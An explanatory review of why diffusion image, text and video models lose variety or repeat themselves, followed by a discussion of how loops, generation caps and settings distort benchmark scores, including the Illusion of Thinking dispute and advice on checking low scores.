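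The rule is not exact, because the sampler works with distributions that noise has blurred, and raising a distribution to a power after blurring it gives a different result from doing so before. Suppose two kinds of image have shares of 80 and 20 percent, and noise turns a quarter of each kind into the other. Squaring the shares first gives 94 to 6, which the noise blurs to 72 to 28. Blurring first gives 65 to 35, which squaring changes to 78 to 22. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, credit this point to work from 2023 and cite a later finding that two standard samplers give different results under the same guidance, with neither result matching the rule.

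Their own theory gives an exact answer for a simplified case. Images that fit the prompt form several clusters, all equally far from a central point. Images made without a prompt form a single cluster around that point, because models produce much cruder pictures without a prompt. The probability of an image x under guidance is then

S(x) × γ^(n/2) × exp(−((γ − 1) / 2γ) × ‖z(x)‖²).

Here n is the number of dimensions, and z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, with its length measured relative to the width of the clusters. S(x) describes the original clusters with their distances from the centre and their variances both multiplied by γ. The sampler would produce S(x) if the starting noise also had γ times its usual variance. The noise keeps its usual variance, so images that come from extreme starting noise are rarer than they would be under S(x).

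Guidance therefore exaggerates the features of each cluster and draws samples towards the image that would result from no starting noise, a kind of prototype for the prompt. The pull is limited because (γ − 1)/2γ stays below 0.5. It is 0.375 at γ = 4 and 0.458 at γ = 12. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the weighting around the prototype can't become narrower than one of the original clusters, however strong the guidance.

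They tested the theory on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models of their own. Starting from zero noise gave badly distorted pictures, so they approximated the prototype by removing from the noise only the broad patterns, which determine layout. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two kinds at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. Across 512 starting noises per prompt, the kind that matched the prototype became more common as γ rose, but the other kind still appeared even at high γ.

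This agrees with the theory, although "almost evenly" doesn't fully rule out the rule of thumb. If two kinds are equally common without a prompt and split 52 to 48 with it, the rule gives 72 to 28 at γ = 12. The theory's advantage is that it predicts which kind will dominate. Its main weakness is that it assumes all clusters have the same shape with and without the prompt, which Pfrommer and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

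Guidance doesn't change the network's weights, so a user can recover the lost variety by lowering γ, though the pictures become less convincing. The loss can still be lasting, because engineers often train faster models to imitate guided output, and those models inherit its bias.

### Samplers that add no fresh noise

A deterministic sampler uses randomness only for the starting noise, while a stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Deterministic samplers are popular because they need fewer steps, but Zhang and colleagues found that the samples they produce cluster too tightly, even within a single mode. A model sampled this way might still produce both men and women, for example, but with too many faces turned the same way.

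The team trained hundreds of networks on artificial data and on small photographs of objects and faces. For each generated image, they counted how many other generated images were within a fixed distance, then compared the most crowded generated images with the most crowded training images. Deterministic samplers produced more crowding, especially with larger networks and longer training. Stochastic samplers produced little crowding in any setting.

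The cause lies partly in how the network learns. When a mixture is almost all noise, estimating the noise is easy, since the network only has to return its input. Yet larger networks did this worse than smaller ones. The problem went away when the team trained them on high-noise mixtures alone, so learning the harder low-noise task seems to interfere with the easy one. The resulting errors change little from one step to the next, so a deterministic sampler keeps following the same error and neighbouring paths merge. Adding fresh noise moves the sample around, so the errors tend to cancel. In a test on data with two clusters, sharp peaks had already formed after the first fifth of the sampling process.

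Using separate networks for high and low noise reduced the crowding, as did adding a skip connection that lets the network easily return its input. Adding random corrections during sampling also helped. Since changes to the network and to the sampler each helped, the crowding probably requires both a flawed network and a deterministic sampler. Zhang and colleagues consider the network the larger cause and the sampler mainly a trigger, partly because several deterministic samplers gave similar results with the same network.

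### Distillation into a few steps

Distillation can train an image model to generate a picture in four steps instead of 50, but the faster model's pictures are usually less varied. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that most of this loss happens in the first step.

The researchers calculated the finished image that the network's estimate implied at each step. The original model, SDXL, needed about 30 percent of its steps to settle the layout, while distilled versions needed only one step. To test whether that first step causes the loss of variety, the researchers ran the original model for the first step only and let the distilled model complete the picture. They measured variety as the average difference between pairs of pictures in sets of 100, on a scale designed to match human judgements. The table gives each result as a percentage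 of the original model's variety.

| Prompt | Distilled model | Original for first step, then distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset beach | 68% | 94% |
| Person | 72% | 95% |
| Futuristic city | 84% | 119% |
| Cute puppy | 85% | 114% |
| Van Gogh art | 91% | 109% |
| All five together | 78% | 104% |

Replacing one step restored all of the lost variety on average, though not for the beach or the person. It took about as long as the distilled model alone, 0.64 seconds per picture compared with 9.22 for the original. Skipping the distilled model's first step also increased variety but somewhat reduced quality. This supports the same conclusion, because no other model's step replaced the skipped one.

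The combination scored higher than the original model on three of the five prompts, and restoring the original first step can't fully explain this. Gandikota and Bau got the most variety when they used almost no guidance in the borrowed step, so the gain may come from both undoing distillation and removing guidance.

The rest of the distilled model seems largely intact. Small add-ons trained on the original model, such as one that changes a person's apparent age, also worked on the distilled versions without retraining. By contrast, some distilled reasoning models loop because they failed to learn steps their teachers could take.

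### Changing only the starting noise

If a finished model can still make varied pictures, choosing better starting noise should be enough to produce them. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, tested this on two distilled models. They generated four pictures from random noise, measured how much the pictures differed, and adjusted the starting noise for each one to increase the difference while keeping quality high. The network and the prompt stayed the same. In the table, the effective number of pictures is 4 when all four are completely different and 1 when they are identical.

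| Model | Starting noise | Difference between pictures | Effective number, of 4 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Random | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Best 4 of 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Adjusted | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Random | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Best 4 of 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Adjusted | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

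The method maximises a quantity close to the effective number, so SDXL-Turbo's perfect score is weaker evidence than the difference column, which uses a separate measure. The results of a user study also agreed with the automatic scores.

Even without any adjustment, noise with stronger broad patterns raised the difference from 0.262 to 0.296 in SDXL-Turbo and from 0.307 to 0.362 in FLUX.1 schnell. In the guidance experiments, removing broad patterns from the noise produced the prototype. Both results suggest that much of the variety between pictures depends on these patterns.

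Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, looked for starts where the prompt pulls less strongly. They measured the pull as the distance between the network's first estimates with and without the prompt:

U = ‖estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt‖.

Across 1,000 prompts, with ten starting noises each, a stronger pull went with less varied pictures (a rank correlation of −0.4). This correlation is weak evidence of cause, since a detailed prompt may both pull harder and leave less room for variety. But the team also changed the starting noise directly, shifting it towards a lower U while keeping it close to the usual distribution. The method also adds a little randomness so that different starts don't end up in the same place. On artificial data with nine modes, ordinary starts reached five and the shifted starts reached all nine. The team reports that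 one such shift also made Stable Diffusion's pictures more varied.

These results show that the frozen networks could already make the missing pictures. Much of the variety was therefore lost because the networks turn too many samples of ordinary noise into similar images. The experiments don't show how often random noise would have produced the missing pictures. A search can find starting noise so rare that no user would ever get it by chance, just as a language model can assign a correct solution a probability too small to matter in practice.

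### Text models that fill several places at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, called masks, instead of noise. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, and the sampler fills in some of them. Filling several at once saves time but can create repetitions that the network never predicted.

Suppose the right text is "A B" or "B A", with equal chance. Each place should then be A half the time and B half the time. A sampler that fills both places independently writes "A A" a quarter of the time and "B B" another quarter, so half of its outputs are wrong even though the network's probabilities for each place are correct. *ParallelBench* (2025) describes such errors as a limit that even an ideal model can't overcome when it fills places in parallel.

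Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *D-Loop*, give a general formula for the excess. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of the same token v in two neighbouring places. Independent filling produces "v v" too often by

π₁ × (π₂ − p(v in the second place, given v in the first)).

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25 for each letter. The excess is positive whenever writing a word once makes it less likely to come next, which is true of most words.

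Chen and colleagues measured how often neighbouring tokens were identical in the output of a small diffusion model that drafts blocks of text, each in a single pass, for a larger model to check. The rate was 17.4 percent on school mathematics, 29.4 percent on programming and 42.6 percent on chat. One draft had "how many laps laps Beth" instead of "how many laps Beth", probably because the model could not determine which position the word belonged in.

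They then kept the start of each draft, masked the rest again, and had the same model refill it with the start visible. This cut the repeats from 19.4 to 5.1 percent on mathematics, from 28.8 to 4.9 percent on programming and from 44.5 to 9.0 percent on chat. (The starting rates differ slightly because the team had retrained the model for two passes.) This is strong evidence that the missing context caused most of the repeats. However, the larger model rejects bad drafts, so these repeats slow the system down without reaching the user. Models that fill a text over many steps should also make fewer repeats. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that filling places in turn, or revising them afterwards, prevents invalid combinations.

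Some repetition comes from the network's predictions. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined what a model predicts after "Q: Who is Abraham Lincoln? A:". Near the prompt, its candidates included "president" and "United States". About 25 places further on, the top candidates were words from the prompt, such as "Question" and "Answer", and common words such as "the". With so many blanks in between, the network has little evidence about what belongs there, so it predicts words that are likely anywhere. A sampler that takes the top candidates can then write "the the the".

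The usual remedy divides the text into blocks and fills them from left to right, so that new tokens are placed near finished text. But this method loses much of the speed that made diffusion attractive. Seo and colleagues note that a model taking 1,024 steps to write an answer of about 300 tokens is more than three times slower than one that writes a token per step. Their alternative gives priority to positions near existing text without using strict blocks, and trains the model to avoid repetitive patterns.

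### Answers that end too early

Diffusion language models can also fill most of an answer with end tokens. Asked for a factorial function with 128 tokens allowed, LLaDA, an open diffusion model, wrote it correctly formed as a function. With 1,024 tokens allowed, it wrote "Sure," followed by a long run of end tokens. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trace this to the training data. Engineers pad short answers with end tokens to make all the examples in a batch equally long, so the network learns that late positions nearly always hold one. The sampler first fills the positions where the model is most confident, which are the ones at the end.

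Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, show how the end tokens then spread towards the start. Let F(i) be the share of training answers that have ended before place i. At first the sampler writes end tokens only where F is above one half. Once it has filled every place from r onwards, the chance of an end token at an earlier place i rises from F(i) to

F(i) / F(r).

Suppose 51 percent of training answers end before position 300 and 26 percent before position 100. The sampler first fills position 300 and everything after it with end tokens. This raises the probability of an end token at position 100 from 26 percent to 51 percent (26/51), so the sampler puts one there too. The same process can then extend the end tokens back to positions where only about 13 percent of answers have ended. This calculation assumes that the model has learned the training frequencies exactly, and Liu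 and colleagues found that its initial predictions followed them closely.

In one looping example, preventing the network from attending to the end tokens already in place stopped them from spreading, and the model gave the right answer. Banning end tokens altogether raised LLaDA's accuracy on school mathematics from 28.4 to 70.7 percent, so the early ending had hidden much of the model's ability. But without a way to stop, the model often repeated its reasoning and its answer.

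Changing the padding works better. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of LLaDA on the same examples, padded with end tokens for one version and with a repeating cycle of seven special tokens for the other. With room for 1,024 tokens, accuracy on competition mathematics was 0.9 percent with end tokens and 34.3 percent with the cycle. Answers averaged 1.4 tokens with end tokens and 286 with the cycle. Kim and colleagues argue that a single padding token would cause the same problem as the end token, because the model would also predict it with near certainty in late positions. Liu and colleagues use a single padding token but block the sampler from choosing it.

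### Video that freezes or starts again

Some video models generate frames in order, using earlier frames as context for later ones. Small errors build up, and the picture drifts once the video runs longer than the training videos. *Disen-Forcing* (2026) notes that drift remains even when a model has trained on its own output. A common remedy, borrowed from the attention sinks of language models, is to keep the first frames permanently in the context.

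The fixed frames reduce drift but can cause repetition. *LoL* (2026) reports videos that abruptly return to their first frames at the same points for different prompts, such as frames 132 and 201. The paper attributes these resets to the way the network encodes position, as a set of angles that turn at different speeds. For example, two angles that repeat every 12 and 18 frames line up again after 36, so the network can treat a distant frame as if it were close to the start. The fixed frame numbers support this explanation, because resets caused by content should occur at different times in different videos.

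Other causes depend on content and training. According to *DySink* (2026), opening frames that no longer resemble the current scene can pull the video back towards them and make its motion repeat. *DySink* therefore selects relevant earlier frames during generation, but acknowledges that the position of these frames can also cause collapse. *Disen-Forcing* found that only a few attention heads naturally rely on the first frames. Making those frames available to every head stopped the motion in models whose distillation favoured a few likely outputs over covering the full range.

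Tests for this kind of repetition can miss other kinds. *Rolling Sink* (2026) keeps changing which stored frames the model uses, and shows that its videos stay measurably different from their first frame. The paper notes that a video could pass this test and still repeat a later scene. The store of frames is also finite, so a long enough video could eventually cycle.

### Where the likeness to language-model loops fails

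Of these failures, frozen video is the most similar to a loop in an ordinary language model, because both models use their own earlier output as context. But the resets in *LoL* depend on frame number, whereas a language model can start looping at any point, and its loop gets stronger as copies accumulate.

Ordinary language models loop when earlier copies make another copy more likely. Diffusion language models repeat neighbouring words for almost the opposite reason. They write "laps laps" because they predict the word in each position without using the word being sampled in the other position. The remedies are also opposite. Showing the model the first copy removed most repeats in D-Loop, while *LoopGuard* stops loops in ordinary models by deleting the copies from memory.

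Runs of end tokens are more like ordinary loops, since each end token makes others more likely beside it, and the sampler always picks an end token even when its probability is only just above one half. But these runs spread from right to left, and they leave the user with too little text instead of too much.

An image diffusion model starts each picture from new noise, so nothing carries over from one picture to the next. Even a deterministic sampler can give a different picture for each starting noise, unlike greedy decoding, which gives the same text every time for a given prompt.

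## Whether a model that loops in a test has reached its limit

Suppose a model scores 50 percent on a test and loops on many of the problems it misses. The score shows only that the model fails those problems under that test's settings. Checking whether it would also fail under the settings its developer recommends takes another run. The model has reached the limit of its ability only if it would fail under every reasonable setting. No number of runs can prove this, because some untried setting might work, but it becomes more plausible as more varied attempts fail.

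### Loops that stop at another temperature

*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* contains a clear case of loops that depended on the settings. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit pasted text with a stray comment typed below it, and checked whether the comment ended up in the edited version. They ran most of the models at temperature 0, including MiniMax M2.5, which returned nothing for 27 of 1,500 requests because its reasoning repeated the same paragraph until it reached a limit of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens.

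MiniMax recommends a temperature of 1.0, and Google gives similar advice for Gemini 3. The team reran those 27 requests at 1.0, and 25 finished. The other two looped in three separate attempts, so the team excluded them.

The reruns show that MiniMax M2.5 could finish most of these requests, but not how well, because the study measured stray comments rather than the overall quality of the edits. The two requests that kept looping might reflect a real limit, but chance could also explain them. If each of the 27 requests had a 42 percent chance of looping on any new attempt, about two would loop three times in a row (27 × 0.42³ = 2.0). But in the original runs, one programming example looped in every version of the prompt, so something about that example made a loop likely.

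### Answers that the cap cuts short

A generation cap can lower a model's score even when the model doesn't loop. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with seven caps, keeping the prompts, greedy decoding and scoring rule the same.

| Cap, in tokens | Correct | Answers that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
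| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Truncation caused the low scores, not looping. An endless loop would have reached even the largest cap, but only 0.2 percent of answers, or about three problems, did.

At a cap of 256, only 40.8 percent of answers finished, but the scorer marked 51.6 percent correct. So more than a tenth of all answers must have contained the right number before the cap cut them off.

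Reasoning models need a higher token cap because they reason before they answer. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4 percent. Comparing the two modes at that cap would make reasoning look harmful, when in fact the model ran out of tokens before it could answer.

Panthi and colleagues observed both truncation and loops. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its 4,096-token cap at least once on 122 of 1,800 requests, and all 122 finished after the team raised the cap. A higher cap would probably not have helped MiniMax M2.5, whose loops had already run for at least 32,768 tokens.

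### Scores that belong to the model and its settings together

Verma argues that a score measures a model together with the software and settings that produced it. When Verma applied three different rules for finding the answer in the text to the same set of Qwen3-8B's outputs, the scores ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent. Verma also cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points depending on which of five programs ran it.

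Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* after auditing eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The table shows four of the largest effects they found, none of which they attribute to loops.

| Model and benchmark | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, RedSage-Bench | Let the output continue past its first line break, with a higher cap | 0.0% | 85.9% |
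| GPT-5.4, SecEval | Raised the cap from 5 to 16 tokens | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged-8B, CyberMetric | Replaced greedy decoding with sampling | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, one task in CTI-Bench | Counted unreadable answers as wrong | 100% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 never received the SecEval questions in the first run. The service that hosted it rejects any request with a cap below 16 tokens, so all 2,189 requests failed. Its score of 0.3 percent came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers.

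Switching to sampling changed whether 274 of 500 answers were correct for Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity. The net gain was 200, so 237 answers must have become correct and 37 incorrect. Berriche and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model followed the required answer format, not to its knowledge.

Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers in 1,000, and both were right. The original scoring rule excluded the other 998, which gave a score of 100 percent. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2 percent. Neither figure is close to the 70.9 percent that Gemma-4 scored on the same task under the auditors' standard settings.

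These choices also affect which model looks best. After the auditors standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The documentation did not specify 36 of the 72 settings the auditors checked and contradicted the released code on another eight, so anyone trying to reproduce the original scores would have to guess many of the settings.

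The audit is strong evidence that a score is incomplete without its settings, but a model's ability is still a separate question worth asking. GPT-5.4 could answer most of the SecEval questions all along. A company that will run a model at fixed settings needs the score at those settings, but finding out what the model could do requires scores from a range of reasonable settings.

### Whether looping answers would have been wrong anyway

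A model may instead loop because it can't solve the problem, in which case preventing the loop will only produce a wrong answer. Most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on harder problems, which supports this explanation.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and replaced the changes reasoning training had made to its feed-forward blocks with small add-on networks that approximated them. They made five versions, which differed in how many parts of the add-ons were active at once.

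Some versions often produced degenerate text. Hu and colleagues cut off an output as soon as one sequence of up to five tokens filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window, but still scored any answer that came before the cut. They cut off an average of 3.3 to 12.1 percent of outputs across four tests, depending on the version, compared with 0.2 percent for the original model. Accuracy varied much less between versions. They suggest that degeneration was more common on hard questions, which the models would have got wrong anyway.

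They did not test this idea, and their scoring method is another possible explanation. If a model gave its answer before it began to loop, the loop did not lower its score. Models sometimes loop after solving a problem, as jiguack found with Qwen3.5-9B. Difficulty does not explain the whole pattern either. One version degenerated on 9.2 percent of answers to AMC 2023, a school mathematics contest, but on 4.0 percent of answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

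A more direct test is to remove the loops and count the correct answers that replace them. When Jha's repair removed loops from the pruned model Laguna, both correct and wrong answers became more common. The repair may also have restored some ability, but the mixed result suggests that a looped answer doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

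The best-known dispute about whether a test revealed a model's limit or created one began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* examined sudden drops in accuracy, not loops in particular. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger.

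One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. The solver may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

The models had to write out every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most outputs were far below the 64,000-token cap. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models faced a fundamental limit.

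*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Its simplest objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all get across, yet the test counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later limited the test to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

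Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In one output, a model stopped listing moves to avoid making the answer too long. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token cap has room for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not 13 (81,910). The cap can't explain why models began to fail at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply had put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

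Models also made wrong moves, which stopping early does not explain. Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Long answers could also fail because small errors accumulate. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely right only 37 percent of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the Hanoi results well. A first error near move 40 suggests about one mistake in 40 moves. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, so its mistakes probably became more frequent as the puzzle grew.

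To check whether random sampling caused the errors, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, and it did worse. With eight disks, its accuracy collapsed at temperature 0, but with sampling it solved 18.2 percent of the puzzles. The difference was larger in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where accuracy with four blocks collapsed at temperature 0 but was 44.1 percent with sampling. Sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, but a test at temperature 0 alone would have underestimated the model's limit.

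The most important disagreement is about what counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result, however. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not help them write out the moves. These results are compatible, because the models apparently knew the procedure but could not carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues regard carrying out the steps as part of reasoning, and compare using a program to using software in an exam on integrating by hand.

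Later experiments weakened the argument about output length. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, although splitting the task may add its own difficulty, because the model has to work out the plan again for each request. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. No answer reached that limit, and the paper concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

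The objection about River Crossing had better support. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

The same study also produced real loops. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns proposing moves in the Tower of Hanoi, they began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The model did clearly better without a partner, so these loops came at least partly from the set-up.

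*Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), places the Apple paper among the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. On that view, the failures are real but narrow, which fits the evidence fairly well. The models could not reliably write out long solutions under ordinary settings, even with plenty of room. The tests do not show that they would fail under all reasonable settings if a working program counts as a solution. All the models date from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

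### How to score looped answers

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 problems correctly, answers 20 wrongly and loops on 30. If it would have solved a fraction q of the looped problems without looping, its loop-free score is

(50 + 30q) / 100.

Without the loops, the model would score 50 percent if it solved none of the 30 problems it had looped on, and 80 percent if it solved them all. This range assumes that the other 70 answers stay the same, but changing the temperature can change those too, as it did for Primus-Merged.

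Leaving out the looped answers gives 50/70, or 71 percent. This assumes that the model would have solved the looped problems as often as the ones it finished. Since loops tend to occur on harder problems, 71 percent is probably too high. If the model would have solved 40 percent of the looped problems, its score without loops would be 62 percent.

How testers count looped answers can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model never loops and solves 60 percent of the same problems. It scores higher than the first model if looped answers count as wrong, but lower if testers leave them out. The first model's range of 50 to 80 percent includes 60, so testers can't tell from these results which model would do better without loops.

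Rerunning only the looped answers seems like a fair solution, but it gives extra attempts to models that fail by looping and none to models that fail by giving wrong answers. Suppose that one model answers each problem correctly with probability 0.4, answers wrongly with probability 0.2 and loops with probability 0.4. Another answers correctly with probability 0.4 and wrongly with probability 0.6. Both score 40 percent on a single attempt. If testers rerun each looped answer up to three times, the first model's expected score rises to

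0.4 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³) = 0.65,

while the second stays at 40 percent. A fairer test would give both models the same number of attempts at every problem, as pass@k does.

Rerunning looped answers at a different temperature also mixes two settings in the final score, which then doesn't measure performance at either one. This happened with MiniMax M2.5, and Panthi and colleagues warn that differences between the models in their study may not come from the models alone. Their comparisons within MiniMax M2.5 are safer, because every effect kept its direction and statistical significance when they repeated them without the 27 looped requests.

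### When a low score informs a safety decision

Underestimates matter most when a test is meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computer systems, and will add safeguards if it succeeds at 60 percent or more of the tasks. With the results above, counting loops as failures gives 50 percent, so the developer doesn't add safeguards. But without loops the model might succeed at up to 80 percent.

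Someone who wants to misuse the model can change the test's settings, for example by raising the temperature or adding a repetition penalty, or can retry until an attempt finishes. If the weights are public, they can also retrain the model to loop less. A safety decision should therefore be based on what the model could do under any reasonable settings, and the cautious figure is the top of the range until more runs narrow it. For a claim that a model is reliable enough to work unattended, the cautious figure is the bottom of the range, because a user whose request loops gets no answer.

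The error on SecEval shows how much a test can underestimate a model's ability. SecEval tests knowledge of security, not the ability to attack a system, but the same five-token cap in a test of dangerous abilities could have made GPT-5.4 look harmless.

### Checking a low score

A short procedure can show how much of a low score comes from loops and settings:

1. Record why each output stopped, and report loops separately from coherent answers that reached the cap. Verma also recommends reporting the cap, the typical and longest output lengths, and the conditions that end an output.
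2. On a separate sample of problems, raise the cap until almost no coherent answer reaches it and the score levels off.
3. Run the whole test at temperature 0, at the developer's recommended temperature and at one higher value, with several attempts per problem.
4. Decide before seeing any results which answers to rerun and how often. Apply the same rule to every model, and report the scores before and after the reruns.
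5. Read a sample of the looped outputs. Check that the problem has a solution, whether the model had already given the right answer, and whether it was making progress when the loop began.
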